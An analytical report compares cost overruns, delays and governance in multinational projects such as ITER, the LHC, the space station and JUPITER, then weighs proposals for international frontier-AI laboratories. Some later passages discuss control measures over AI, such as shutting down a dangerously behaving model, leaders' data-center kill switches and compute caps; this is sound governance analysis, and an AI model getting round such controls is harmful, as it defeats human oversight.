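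Under ITER's firmer rule, a member that leaves still owes its construction contribution. That contribution would be hard to collect, because arbitration is voluntary and the ITER Agreement preserves whatever immunity governments have in one another's courts. The agreement also has no equivalent of CERN's rule that a state in arrears loses its vote.

Article 26 of the ITER Agreement probably discourages members from leaving. The United States has been free to leave since October 2017 but has stayed. If it left, it would still owe its components and cash for construction, and it would lose its vote and its place in the experiments. It may also have stayed for other reasons, including its own fusion research.

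The rule is much less effective against slow payment. Suppose an American delay keeps ITER's assembly crews waiting and adds €100 million to the central budget. The United States pays one eleventh of that, or about €9 million, and the other members pay €91 million. Congress also has to pay to keep American engineers and factories on the job for longer, but not until a later year, when a different Congress may be in office.

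## Whether shared control caused the overruns

Comparing multinational projects with national ones suggests that shared control added some cost and delay, but that a single owner would probably have had much of the overrun too. ITER, whose first operation has slipped by 18 years, is the usual example of a slow multinational project. Its delay alone is little evidence about shared control, because national projects also run late and over budget.

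### How often large projects overrun

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, including roads, railways, dams and power plants. It compares each project's final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, excluding inflation. Average overruns ranged from 24 percent for roads to 85 percent for dams, with rail at 40 percent. Estimates did not get more accurate between 1927 and 2013.

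Flyvbjerg's best-known claim, that nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget, appears in his *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014). His *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the same proportion for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. The proportion is lower in his later data. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), compared 23 types of project. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* reports that 5,360 of the study's 11,011 projects were in information technology, and that only 41 percent of those went over budget. Even if every other project overran, the share for the whole sample would be 71 percent.

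The type of project makes a large difference. Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) gives average overruns from a database of more than 16,000 projects. Friedemann, in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, quotes it at length, and Lin, in *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*, and *How big energy projects get done* give more of its figures:

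| Project type | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Flyvbjerg attributes the difference to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders improve as they go. A nuclear plant is close to a one-off, and all its parts have to work together before it produces anything. ITER is much more like the nuclear plant.

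Overruns also vary widely around these averages. Among the nuclear power projects, 55 percent overran by at least 50 percent, and those projects overran by 204 percent on average. ITER's estimate had tripled by 2014, an increase of about 200 percent, which is close to that group's average. The comparison is rough because ITER's figure includes inflation and its costs have risen since. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) went about 20 percent over budget, slightly less than the average road project.

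Cost overruns vary so widely that a terrible example of almost any kind of project is easy to find. The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400 percent more than its estimate, but few people would use it as an argument against national projects.

Researchers disagree about why estimates are so often low. Flyvbjerg emphasizes optimism and deliberate underestimation. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, reported that critics led by Love say he has overplayed both. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, by Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, critiques the critics' work in reply. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* lists design changes, added scope and rising prices as explanations that recur in reviews of large projects, and all three can occur in a project with one owner.

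### Two American science projects

The Superconducting Super Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope resemble the joint science projects more than roads and power plants do, because they were designed for research. The US government controlled both projects.

The collider was to be a ring in Texas 54 miles (87 kilometers) around, three times the size of the LHC. GAO's *Super Collider Estimates and Germany's Industrially Produced Magnets* (1991) traces the estimates back to $4 billion in 1984, with a warning that they did not all cover the same things. According to Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, GAO's testimony to Congress, later estimates rose as follows:

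| Year | Estimated cost, including expected inflation | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | 1996 |
| 1991 | $8.25 billion | 1999 |
| 1993 | More than $11 billion | About the end of 2002 |

About $1.2 billion of the last increase was for items the Department of Energy had left out in 1991, including $543 million for the detectors. At least another $1.6 billion came from a White House plan to spend less each year and finish three years later. The laboratory calculated that it would never finish on $550 million a year, because overheads and inflation would use up most of the money after 2000.

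The contractor for the Superconducting Super Collider, a nonprofit group of research universities, lacked the procedures for managing such a large project and had to develop them during the work. In early 1993 GAO expected construction and engineering services to cost $630 million more than their baseline of $1.26 billion. Foreign partners can hardly have caused these problems, since by late 1992 the Department of Energy had received only about $15 million of the $1.7 billion it wanted from other countries. Congress canceled the collider in October 1993.

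NASA's early estimates for the Webb telescope ranged from $1 billion to $3.5 billion, with a launch between 2007 and 2011. In *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes*, Russell (2021) reported that NASA set a baseline of $4.96 billion in 2009 and planned to launch in June 2014. By 2021 the cost had reached $9.66 billion, 95 percent above the baseline, and the launch was 90 months late. Russell blamed technical and management problems, poor work by contractors and a small reserve.

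NASA built Webb with international partners, and GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) noted that those partners had to resolve problems with the launch rocket. But these problems accounted for only about two months of the 90-month delay.

The book puts Webb's overrun at 450 percent and its final cost at $8.8 billion, which implies a starting estimate of $1.6 billion. That estimate must date from well before NASA approved the project. Critics of joint projects often measure overruns from equally early figures, such as the $8 billion estimate for Reagan's space station. The average overruns in Flyvbjerg's database are measured from the decision to build, which by itself makes them lower.

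Webb was also unusually bad for NASA. Using data mostly from mid-2018, GAO found that the agency's major projects were 27.6 percent over their cost baselines and about 13 months late on average, and that Webb was largely responsible for the recent deterioration. A national agency can therefore do much better than ITER when it builds more familiar spacecraft.

### Studies that compare joint and national programs

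Few researchers have compared joint and national programs directly, and most who have were studying weapons. In *Cost and Schedule Implications of Multinational Coproduction*, Rich, Stanley and colleagues (1984) examined many American and European programs, both national and multinational, including the jointly manufactured F-16 fighter. They thought such programs could work if governments structured them properly. But they were studying shared production, which is simpler than shared design because the partners already have a working aircraft to copy.

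*Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014), the most direct test, found no evidence that defense and aerospace programs take longer to develop when more countries take part. A regression on a limited sample suggested the same, as did a comparison of Boeing with Airbus, which began as a European partnership.

Development times vary by many years for technical reasons, so the small sample behind that result could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hartley and Braddon acknowledge that poor data made their simple question hard to answer. They also measured efficiency by time, which could miss higher costs because governments can keep a joint program on schedule by spending more on it.

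Auditors can sometimes better estimate the effect of shared control by examining a single program in detail. For example, British auditors attributed about 40 percent of the Eurofighter's delay to the way the four partner countries worked together.

### The square-root rule

According to a rule of thumb in defense economics associated with Keith Hartley, when *n* countries develop something together, the total development cost rises by a factor of about the square root of *n*, and the development time by a factor of about the cube root of *n*. Each partner still saves money, because it pays only one *n*th of the larger total.

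Suppose one country could develop a fighter alone for $10 billion in 10 years. If total cost rises with the square root of the number of partners, four equal partners would spend $20 billion, or $5 billion each, half the cost of going alone. If development time rises with the cube root, they would take about 16 years.

| Partners | Total cost | Cost to each | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion | 10 |
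| 2 | $14.1 billion | $7.1 billion | 12.6 |
| 3 | $17.3 billion | $5.8 billion | 14.4 |
| 4 | $20 billion | $5 billion | 15.9 |
| 7 | $26.5 billion | $3.8 billion | 19.1 |

If the rule is right, governments can reasonably join a project that they know is inefficient. The rule predicts a high cost, not an overrun. If four governments believed the rule, they would budget $20 billion and 16 years, and might finish on time and on budget. They would overrun only if they had promised their parliaments a lower cost.

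The evidence for the rule is poor. Testing it properly would require knowing what one country would have paid for the same aircraft, and nobody develops the same aircraft both alone and jointly. The square root, which raises *n* to the power of 0.5, is also a choice. With a power of 0.3, each of four partners would pay 38 percent of the national cost, and with 0.7 each would pay 66 percent. Some cost estimators use a different formula altogether, and it is practically impossible to calibrate either one.

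Hartley and Braddon found no sign of the longer schedules that the rule predicts. But under the rule, going from two partners to four adds only 26 percent to the schedule, and their sample may have been too small to detect an increase of that size.

The Eurofighter allows a rough check of the rule. Britain received its first aircraft almost 18 years after the Turin agreement of 1985. Without the 22 months of delay that auditors attributed to cooperation, delivery would have taken 16 years, so cooperation lengthened the program by about 11 percent, far less than the rule's 60 percent. But the auditors measured delay against a schedule that four governments had approved, and that schedule may already have allowed for slow joint decisions. Cooperation could therefore have added much more than 11 percent.

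### Which projects governments share, approve and finish

Governments rarely share a project that they could easily afford and manage alone. They shared ITER partly because it was expensive and difficult, and no country has built a comparable reactor by itself. Anyone who compares ITER's overruns with those of a railway will therefore blame shared control for some problems that come from the physics.

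Low estimates also have a better chance of approval. Friedemann's extracts include a remark by Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". Flyvbjerg and Bester point out that favoring low estimates can cause overruns even when planners are honest. Suppose six projects will each cost 100, and their planners estimate 80, 90, 95, 105, 110 and 120. The estimates are right on average. If the government approves only the projects estimated below 100, it budgets 265 for three projects that will cost 300, an overrun of 13 percent.

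Joint projects could suffer more from this, because several parliaments have to accept the price. ITER's members approved construction believing the design was nearly complete, when it was probably about 40 percent complete. But each government can also have its own experts check the estimate. It is not clear which effect is larger.

Leaving out canceled projects also distorts the comparison. Flyvbjerg's database includes only completed projects, so it would exclude the Super Collider, which was on course to cost at least double its 1987 price with over 80 percent of the work still to do. If governments cancel their worst national projects but have to finish their worst joint ones, the surviving joint projects will look worse than the surviving national ones even if both groups were equally well run.

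### Projects that treaties kept alive

The space station survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote in June 1993, and in October the House refused to fund the Super Collider. Canada, Europe and Japan had joined the station project in 1988 and were building hardware for it. The collider had almost no foreign money and no treaty partner to protest to the State Department if it was cancelled.

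GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) predicted that funding would become more secure as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not help. But Congress stopped the project after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion, so past spending alone was evidently not enough to protect it.

The two votes are weak evidence that foreign partners saved the station. The projects had different supporters, and prominent physicists from other fields testified against the collider. The Webb telescope survived a 95 percent cost increase without a treaty like ITER's. A partnership also doesn't protect a project until governments have firmly committed to it, and France, Germany and Spain dropped their joint fighter jet before reaching that point.

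ITER is better evidence. Its members stayed after the harsh 2013 review and after the estimated cost tripled, and they would still have owed their construction contributions if they had left. Without the treaty, at least one would probably have left. A treaty can also protect a bad project, so whether a departure would have been a loss depends on how useful the reactor turns out to be.

### The cases side by side

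The costs below are only roughly comparable. The figures for ITER, the F-35 and the Super Collider include inflation, while those for FAIR and the European XFEL do not. The British-Italian-Japanese fighter is too new to include.

| Project | Who decides | How members pay | Who gets the work | Delay | Cost increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Seven members, unanimous on the total budget | Mostly parts | Negotiated shares | 18 years | At least tripled by 2014 |
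| Space station (American costs) | United States leads | Own modules and barter | Each partner builds its own modules | About 4 years | 72% |
| Ariane 6 | ESA's participating states | Cash | In proportion to payments | 4 years | No clear baseline |
| LHC accelerator | Majority vote, usually consensus on big questions | Mostly cash | Mostly the lowest bidder | About 4 years | About 20% |
| European XFEL | Shareholders' council; Germany pays over half | About half in parts | Agreed part by part | 1 year | At least 5% |
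| ESS | Members' council; hosts pay nearly half | About 38% in parts | Agreed part by part | 4 years | No comparable figure |
| FAIR | Shareholders' council; Germany pays most | Mostly cash | Agreed part by part | About 10 years | More than doubled |
| Eurofighter (British costs) | All four governments | Cash, for their own fleets | In proportion to planned orders | 4.5 years | 75% per aircraft |
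| A400M | Airbus manages; seven governments negotiate | Fixed-price contract | Airbus chooses, under political pressure | Almost 4 years | 26% by 2010 |
| F-35 (American costs) | United States leads | Cash | Mostly competition | Over 10 years | 108% |
| Franco-German-Spanish fighter | Governments and companies must agree | Cash | Roughly equal shares | Canceled after 9 years | — |
| Super Collider | United States | Cash | American contractors | About 6 years, then canceled | More than doubled |
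| Webb telescope | United States | Mostly cash | Mostly NASA's contractors | 7.5 years | 95% |

No decision-making arrangement kept these projects on schedule. The F-35 roughly doubled in cost under a clear leader, and so did the two science projects that the United States controlled. ITER has the longest delay, but it combines unanimous decision-making, contributions paid in components, guaranteed work for members and a machine that nobody had built before. Thirteen projects that differ in so many ways are too few for any statistical method to separate those causes.

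In-kind payment, in which members supply parts instead of cash, explains overruns less well than it first appears to. The European XFEL received about half of its contributions in kind and opened a year late, whereas FAIR received a much smaller share in kind and is about ten years late. But FAIR also ran short of money and lost its Russian suppliers, so the comparison does not rule out in-kind payment as a cause.

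There is better evidence that repetition limits overruns. The LHC and the European XFEL had the smallest measured overruns, and both needed many copies of the same magnets or accelerator modules. Two accelerators are weak evidence on their own, but Flyvbjerg found the same pattern in a much larger set of projects.

The table probably understates the damage from shared control, because it measures delay only against an approved schedule. ITER's 18-year delay, for example, excludes the five years its partners spent negotiating the site and the treaty, and a single owner could have skipped most of those negotiations.

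## The pace of treaty projects beside the pace of frontier AI

ITER's partners could spend five years negotiating and then build much the same reactor, because fusion technology had changed little in the meantime. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a joint AI laboratory that took as long to negotiate would start with a badly outdated plan.

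### How long governments take

| Project | Proposal to agreement | Agreement to first large contract | Agreement to operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | 21 years, then 11 months to ratify | 1 year | 28 years (planned) |
| Space station, with Russia | 4 years 5 months | Partners were already building | 2 years 9 months |
| Eurofighter | About 2 years | — | 18 years |
| A400M | 6 years | Same contract | 10 years |
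| British-Italian-Japanese fighter | 1 year | About 2½ years | 12 years (planned) |
| LHC | No new treaty | — | 15 years |
| Ariane 6 | No new treaty | — | 9½ years |
| JUPITER supercomputer | No new treaty | 16 months | 3 years 3 months |

CERN, the European Space Agency and Europe's supercomputing body already existed when their members took on the last three projects in the table. The count for those projects therefore starts at the members' approval or, for JUPITER, at the choice of site.

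The ITER figure depends on where the count starts. ITER's *Ten years later* counts 21 years to the day from the 1985 Geneva summit to the signing. But ITER (2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev in June 1973, which would make it 33 years. The partners spent much of that time on research and design, so the fairest measure of the diplomacy is the five years from the start of negotiations in November 2001. They settled the site on 28 June 2005 (Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics) and took another 17 months to sign.

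ITER moved quickly at first once the treaty was in force. CORDIS's *Signing of first procurement arrangement marks ITER project progress* describes a Council meeting just over a month later, when the project was ready to start buying major parts. Construction on the site began in 2010.

The ITER Council considered its most recent change of baseline at three of its half-yearly meetings. Barabaschi had been working on a realistic timeline since he took office, according to NucNet. When he presented it in June 2024, the Council wanted further evaluation (ITER, 2024). The Council endorsed the overall approach that November, and in June 2025 it had the managers continue with the plan's first phase (ITER, 2025).

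Meanwhile, crews kept building the reactor. They installed the second sector module about six weeks ahead of schedule, just hours before the June 2025 meeting began. A slow council does less damage when managers already have the parts, money and instructions they need.

### How fast AI is growing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2026 that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

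The largest data centers are growing faster still. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to that of about 760,000 in May 2026.

Companies can fill a prepared site with chips in less than a year. Epoch AI's data show that Colossus 2, a SpaceX site, went from no computing power in early September 2025 to 280,000 H100 equivalents by 19 October. Work on the site had begun by February. The largest sites take longer. Meta's Hyperion had no computing power in December 2024 and should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, about three years later.

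Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for much of the spending. Their capital spending plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), which is roughly ten times the highest estimate of ITER's total cost. Tom's Hardware put the same companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion. They may not be able to keep increasing it this fast. With Oracle included, their capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

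New models also appear quickly. Google released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November 2026, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. The ITER Council would have met at most once in those seven weeks.

### Converting a delay into growth

If quarterly sales of computing power double every nine months, they grow during a delay by a factor of

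growth = 2^(months/9)

A six-month delay is two-thirds of a doubling period, or a factor of about 1.6. An eighteen-month delay, as long as the dispute over ITER's site, is two doubling periods, or a factor of 4.

| Interval | Months | Growth at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation of ITER's new baseline to the Council's endorsement | 5 | 1.5 |
| Between ITER Council meetings, on average | 6 | 1.6 |
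| Ratification of the ITER Agreement | 11 | 2.3 |
| ITER site dispute | 18 | 4 |
| Between ESA's main funding meetings | 36 | 16 |
| JUPITER, from the call for a host to the opening | 45 | 32 |
| ITER negotiations, 2001 to 2006 | 60 | About 100 |

Suppose several governments plan to buy chips equal to 1 percent of a quarter's worldwide sales, measured by computing power, but first argue for eighteen months about where to put them. By then, their original order will equal only 0.25 percent of a quarter's sales, and they would have to buy four times as much computing power to get back to 1 percent.

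The formula measures how outdated a hardware plan becomes. A plan that fixes a budget becomes outdated more slowly than one that fixes a list of chips, because newer chips usually provide more computing power for the same money. Governments that waited to buy would therefore get some of the growth in computing power without spending more, but they would still fall behind companies, which are also increasing their spending each year.

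The results also depend heavily on the growth rate. At the 2023 rate, growth over six months would be a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.6. If the doubling time lengthened to eighteen months, growth during the site dispute would be a factor of 2 instead of 4. The formula is useless over very long periods, such as the 21 years between the Geneva summit and the ITER Agreement, for which it gives a factor of 268 million.

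The formula also does not measure the quality of decisions. A council that spends six months finding a serious flaw in a security plan has probably used the time well, because approving the bad plan in a week would have saved nothing. A laboratory with less computing power might also do better research than a larger competitor.

### JUPITER

JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, is the closest example of governments buying AI computing power together. It belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries have jointly bought supercomputers since 2018.

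EuroHPC invited countries to host JUPITER in December 2021 and chose Jülich in June 2022 (EuroHPC JU, 2022). It opened the tender in January 2023 and signed a contract with Eviden and ParTec that October (EuroHPC JU, *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed*, 2023). Chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva opened JUPITER on 5 September 2025.

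That was later than planned. When EuroHPC chose the site, it intended to start installing Jupiter in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Europe's first exascale supercomputer to be located in Germany*. By the time of the contract, the launch was expected in 2024, according to Helmholtz's *Europe's Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* (2023). Schöne's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated* reports that trial operation began in May 2025 and that the machine was still only "almost complete" at its opening.

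EuroHPC paid half of the costs, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, puts the total at €500 million, with €273 million for the machine and services from its suppliers and €227 million for power, cooling and operating staff.

EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025) says the JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each includes a processor of the same generation as the H100, so JUPITER has roughly 24,000 H100 equivalents. The largest private site had about 300,000 when JUPITER opened, more than twelve times as many. By May 2026 the largest site was more than thirty times JUPITER's size. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at over 15 million in January 2026, of which JUPITER had less than 0.2 percent.

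Much of this gap opened after the governments signed the contract. JUPITER took 23 months to build and open, and at a doubling every seven months, the capacity of the largest site would have grown almost tenfold in that time. Dividing 300,000 by that growth gives about 31,000 H100 equivalents for the largest site in October 2023, not many more than JUPITER has. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's trend starts in August 2024.

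Buying faster would have given Europe a machine near the frontier, but only for a while, because the companies were spending far more and kept adding chips, whereas EuroHPC had paid for one machine. EuroHPC will not have a second machine of this class until 2027, about four years after it chose a French site for it.

JUPITER is also an easier case than a joint AI laboratory. It had only three funders, two of them German, and an existing organization bought it. The governments did not have to agree on what model to train or who could hold its weights, since they were buying a machine for many different users.

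JUPITER was still fifth in the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But the TOP500 evidently leaves out most of the companies' data centers, since Epoch AI lists dozens with more computing power than JUPITER.

### Europe's AI gigafactories

Europe's next attempt is much larger. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a partnership with companies "akin to a CERN for AI". According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the partnership would finance four AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest chips. The plan was ambitious at the time, when the largest site in Epoch AI's data had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips.

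The EU adopted the legal basis for its AI gigafactories at the beginning of 2026, and on 30 July EuroHPC called for bids, now for up to seven sites. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission expected each site to need at least €4–5 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion was committed when bidding opened.

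The first deadline was 12 November. In October the EU moved it to 3 December because it had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last minute, so this was not necessarily a bad sign. In November EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the call's two lots again, to 4 February 2027, because member states needed time to complete their national budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

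By then, two years will have passed since the proposal, long enough for quarterly sales of AI computing power to grow more than sixfold. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) expects the sites to start operating within 18 months of selection, which is now August 2028 at the earliest for that lot. The plan will be less outdated than this suggests, because bidders can choose newer chips, each equivalent to several H100s. But most of the public money is due to come from an EU budget that starts in 2028, and the governments have not yet agreed on it.

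### What has to be decided every week

A joint AI laboratory would have to make many decisions faster than any council could. Its managers would have to choose which experiments get computing time, stop failing training runs, replace broken hardware and respond to researchers who have other job offers. If a model behaved dangerously, staff would need to be able to shut it down within minutes. The ITER Agreement, as published by the European Commission, already leaves daily management to the director-general.

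Other decisions can wait for a council, including the total budget, each member's share, the admission of new members and the general rules on who may hold a model's weights. The council could spend six months on those rules without making the hardware plan more outdated, provided the laboratory could keep buying chips in the meantime.

It is harder to say whether the council should approve chip orders and model releases. Both can commit the members to a lot of money or risk, but chips and models lose value quickly. Under ITER's draft financial rules of 2006, the director-general needed the Council's approval for any contract above €500,000. JUPITER cost about €11,000 per chip, including installation and maintenance, so a director-general with the same limit could buy about 44 chips without approval. If the council also had to approve every release, and the laboratory released models as often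 as Google did in the fall of 2026, the council would have about fifteen to consider at each half-yearly meeting.

ITER's rules allow for faster decisions. The Council can hold an extraordinary session at the request of a member or the director-general, and the draft rules let the chair circulate a proposal for members to answer within thirty days. At the current rate, quarterly sales of AI computing power grow by only 8 percent in a month, so a laboratory could tolerate that delay in approving a chip order. The greater risk is that the proposal fails, because under the draft rules a single member's objection stops it.

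## Whether a joint AI laboratory could avoid the same delays

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched a joint AI laboratory in Paris, the European Future AI Lab (EFAI). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI has more than €1 billion of initial funding and should start work on frontier models in the second quarter of 2027. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the funding combines €800 million of private commitments over five years with time on public computers.

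If EFAI starts on schedule, it will take four to seven months from launch to operation, whereas JUPITER took 45 months from the call for a host to the opening. EFAI can probably move faster because it does not have to choose a site and build a machine before its researchers start. But EFAI's €1 billion is only about twice JUPITER's cost, and four American companies plan to spend up to $740 billion combined in 2026. Governments can evidently start a small laboratory quickly, but it is much less clear that they could run one that keeps up with those companies.

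### Leaving development to companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that an international organization could compete with private companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Bostrom would leave its development to one or more companies and let investors and governments around the world buy voting shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government would promise not to seize the company. He calls this "basically the status quo" and holds the view without great conviction.

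Relying on existing companies and stock markets is most attractive if AGI arrives soon, because governments would not have to negotiate a treaty or find hundreds of billions of dollars, as they would for a joint laboratory. The laboratory would also have to keep secrets while recruiting from many countries, and some of its staff might have diplomatic protection.

The record supports Bostrom on how quickly a company could start. ITER's partners bargained for five years over a site, the top job, staff posts and hardware, most of which a company's managers can decide themselves. But private management helps less once the work begins. Airbus delivered the A400M almost four years late, and Lockheed Martin's F-35 finished its original development program more than a decade late. AI companies are fast partly because they already have chips, staff and models, and a new company with foreign shareholders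 would start without them.

Foreign shareholders might also get little influence. Bostrom suggests letting founders keep shares with extra votes to persuade them to sell other shares to the public. The US government can limit foreign investors' votes and access to information on security grounds, and it could restrict what an AGI company sells abroad. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program even though Turkey had paid into it.

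Bostrom suggests that a company could protect foreign investors by putting data centers in several countries, or by designing them to run only while enough governments keep sending approval codes. But those governments would first have to agree on where to put the data centers and how many approvals to require, which could easily take a year or two.

### A US-led laboratory modeled on Intelsat

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar would keep the international organization but limit what its members vote on. Partners would have real influence over a small number of decisions, and the United States would make the rest (Forethought, *The International AGI Project Series*, 2026). MacAskill and Hadshar's model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

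Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how quickly Intelsat formed. The US Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, and the first members signed interim agreements two years later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. COMSAT, an American company created by Congress, managed the system and bought the technology competitively from other companies.

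The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes and could not fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of partners holding another 12.5 percent. If the members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the share needed from partners fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

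MacAskill and Hadshar give several reasons for the speed. The United States negotiated with a few allies instead of the United Nations, the Europeans bargained as a bloc, and the interim agreements put off the hardest questions. The United States later lost influence as a result. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40 percent, and COMSAT stopped managing the system.

The eight months from signing to launch somewhat understate the time needed, because COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed. The United States also acted before any private company had built a global network. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, wanted to build one and already led in important parts of the technology, and Congress created COMSAT partly to stop it. A joint AI laboratory would start after several companies had already built frontier models. Its negotiations might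 also be slower, because the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for advanced chips, whereas it did not need its allies' technology for satellites.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a draft treaty. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 percent between them, with the rest reserved or for sale to later members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

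The partners might have more power than this suggests. If the percentages are shares of all possible votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percent for a major decision, and the other founders together have 15. Until later members joined, any founder with more than about a third of a percentage point could block a major decision. If only the founders' shares counted, the United States would have 78 percent of the votes and would need the consent of five of the other eight founders. The treaty would have to specify which rule applies.

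Partners would vote on a few kinds of major decision, including when to deploy a model. They might vote often, given that Google released four models in seven weeks. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that shut down the data centers. If any one leader could use a switch alone, every founding country could veto the whole project.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed giving the partners even less formal power. The United States would lead a partnership with allies and companies, modeled on the F-35 program. The United States would probably consult its allies without giving them votes, because voting could cause gridlock or leave it in the minority. Unhappy allies could still withdraw.

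Belfield compares the cost of a future AI data center with $400 billion of initial research and development for the F-35. That figure is doubtful, since US government auditors put development at $87 billion. Britain, the largest foreign contributor, paid only about $2 billion toward development. The F-35 is therefore weak evidence that allies would share costs of hundreds of billions of dollars while the United States made the decisions. Belfield also ranks an allied project as less feasible than a private or purely national one.

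The space station and the F-35 had roughly the kind of leadership that these proposals recommend. This leadership seems to have helped keep the partners together, but both programs were years late. It also exposed the partners to the leader's domestic politics, as when the Bush administration cut the station's crew in 2001.

### An exclusive right to build frontier AI

A joint laboratory cannot fall behind if nobody else is allowed to build frontier AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international facility with the exclusive right to build it. Member governments would require cloud-computing companies to refuse any other training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The governments would also restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside the consortium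 or broke its rules.

MAGIC would be slow on purpose. Its researchers would first try to design models that matched existing ones and that they could prove safe, and would stop if they failed. A six-month wait for a council meeting might be harmless or even useful to such an organization.

The argument then depends on enforcement, and Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave out both the legal rules for enforcing the ban and its political feasibility. If every country except one joined and the outsider kept training larger models, the members would have to speed up, accept falling behind or force the outsider to stop. Some would probably want to restart their own programs.

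Past projects show how much an outside competitor matters. CERN could start the Large Hadron Collider years late without losing its scientific purpose, partly because Congress had canceled the larger American collider. When Ariane 6 was late, the European Union had to launch satellites on SpaceX rockets. Intelsat tried to exclude competitors by forbidding its members to set up regional systems. The Soviet Union launched its own network in 1971, but it remained small. Intelsat's members did more damage to the monopoly. The 1973 agreements gave them a procedure for setting up separate systems, and regional ones became serious competitors in the 1980s.

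Enforcement would also get harder over time. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower MAGIC's limit as algorithms improve, because developers will need less computing power to build an equally dangerous model. Inspectors would then have to watch more data centers. GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Belfield's figures, which is already 20 times MAGIC's limit. Forethought's 2026 draft sets a higher limit of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's.

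Political support for exclusive rights to build frontier models still seems weak. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. These measures would be a significant change, but companies that passed the tests could keep building frontier models.

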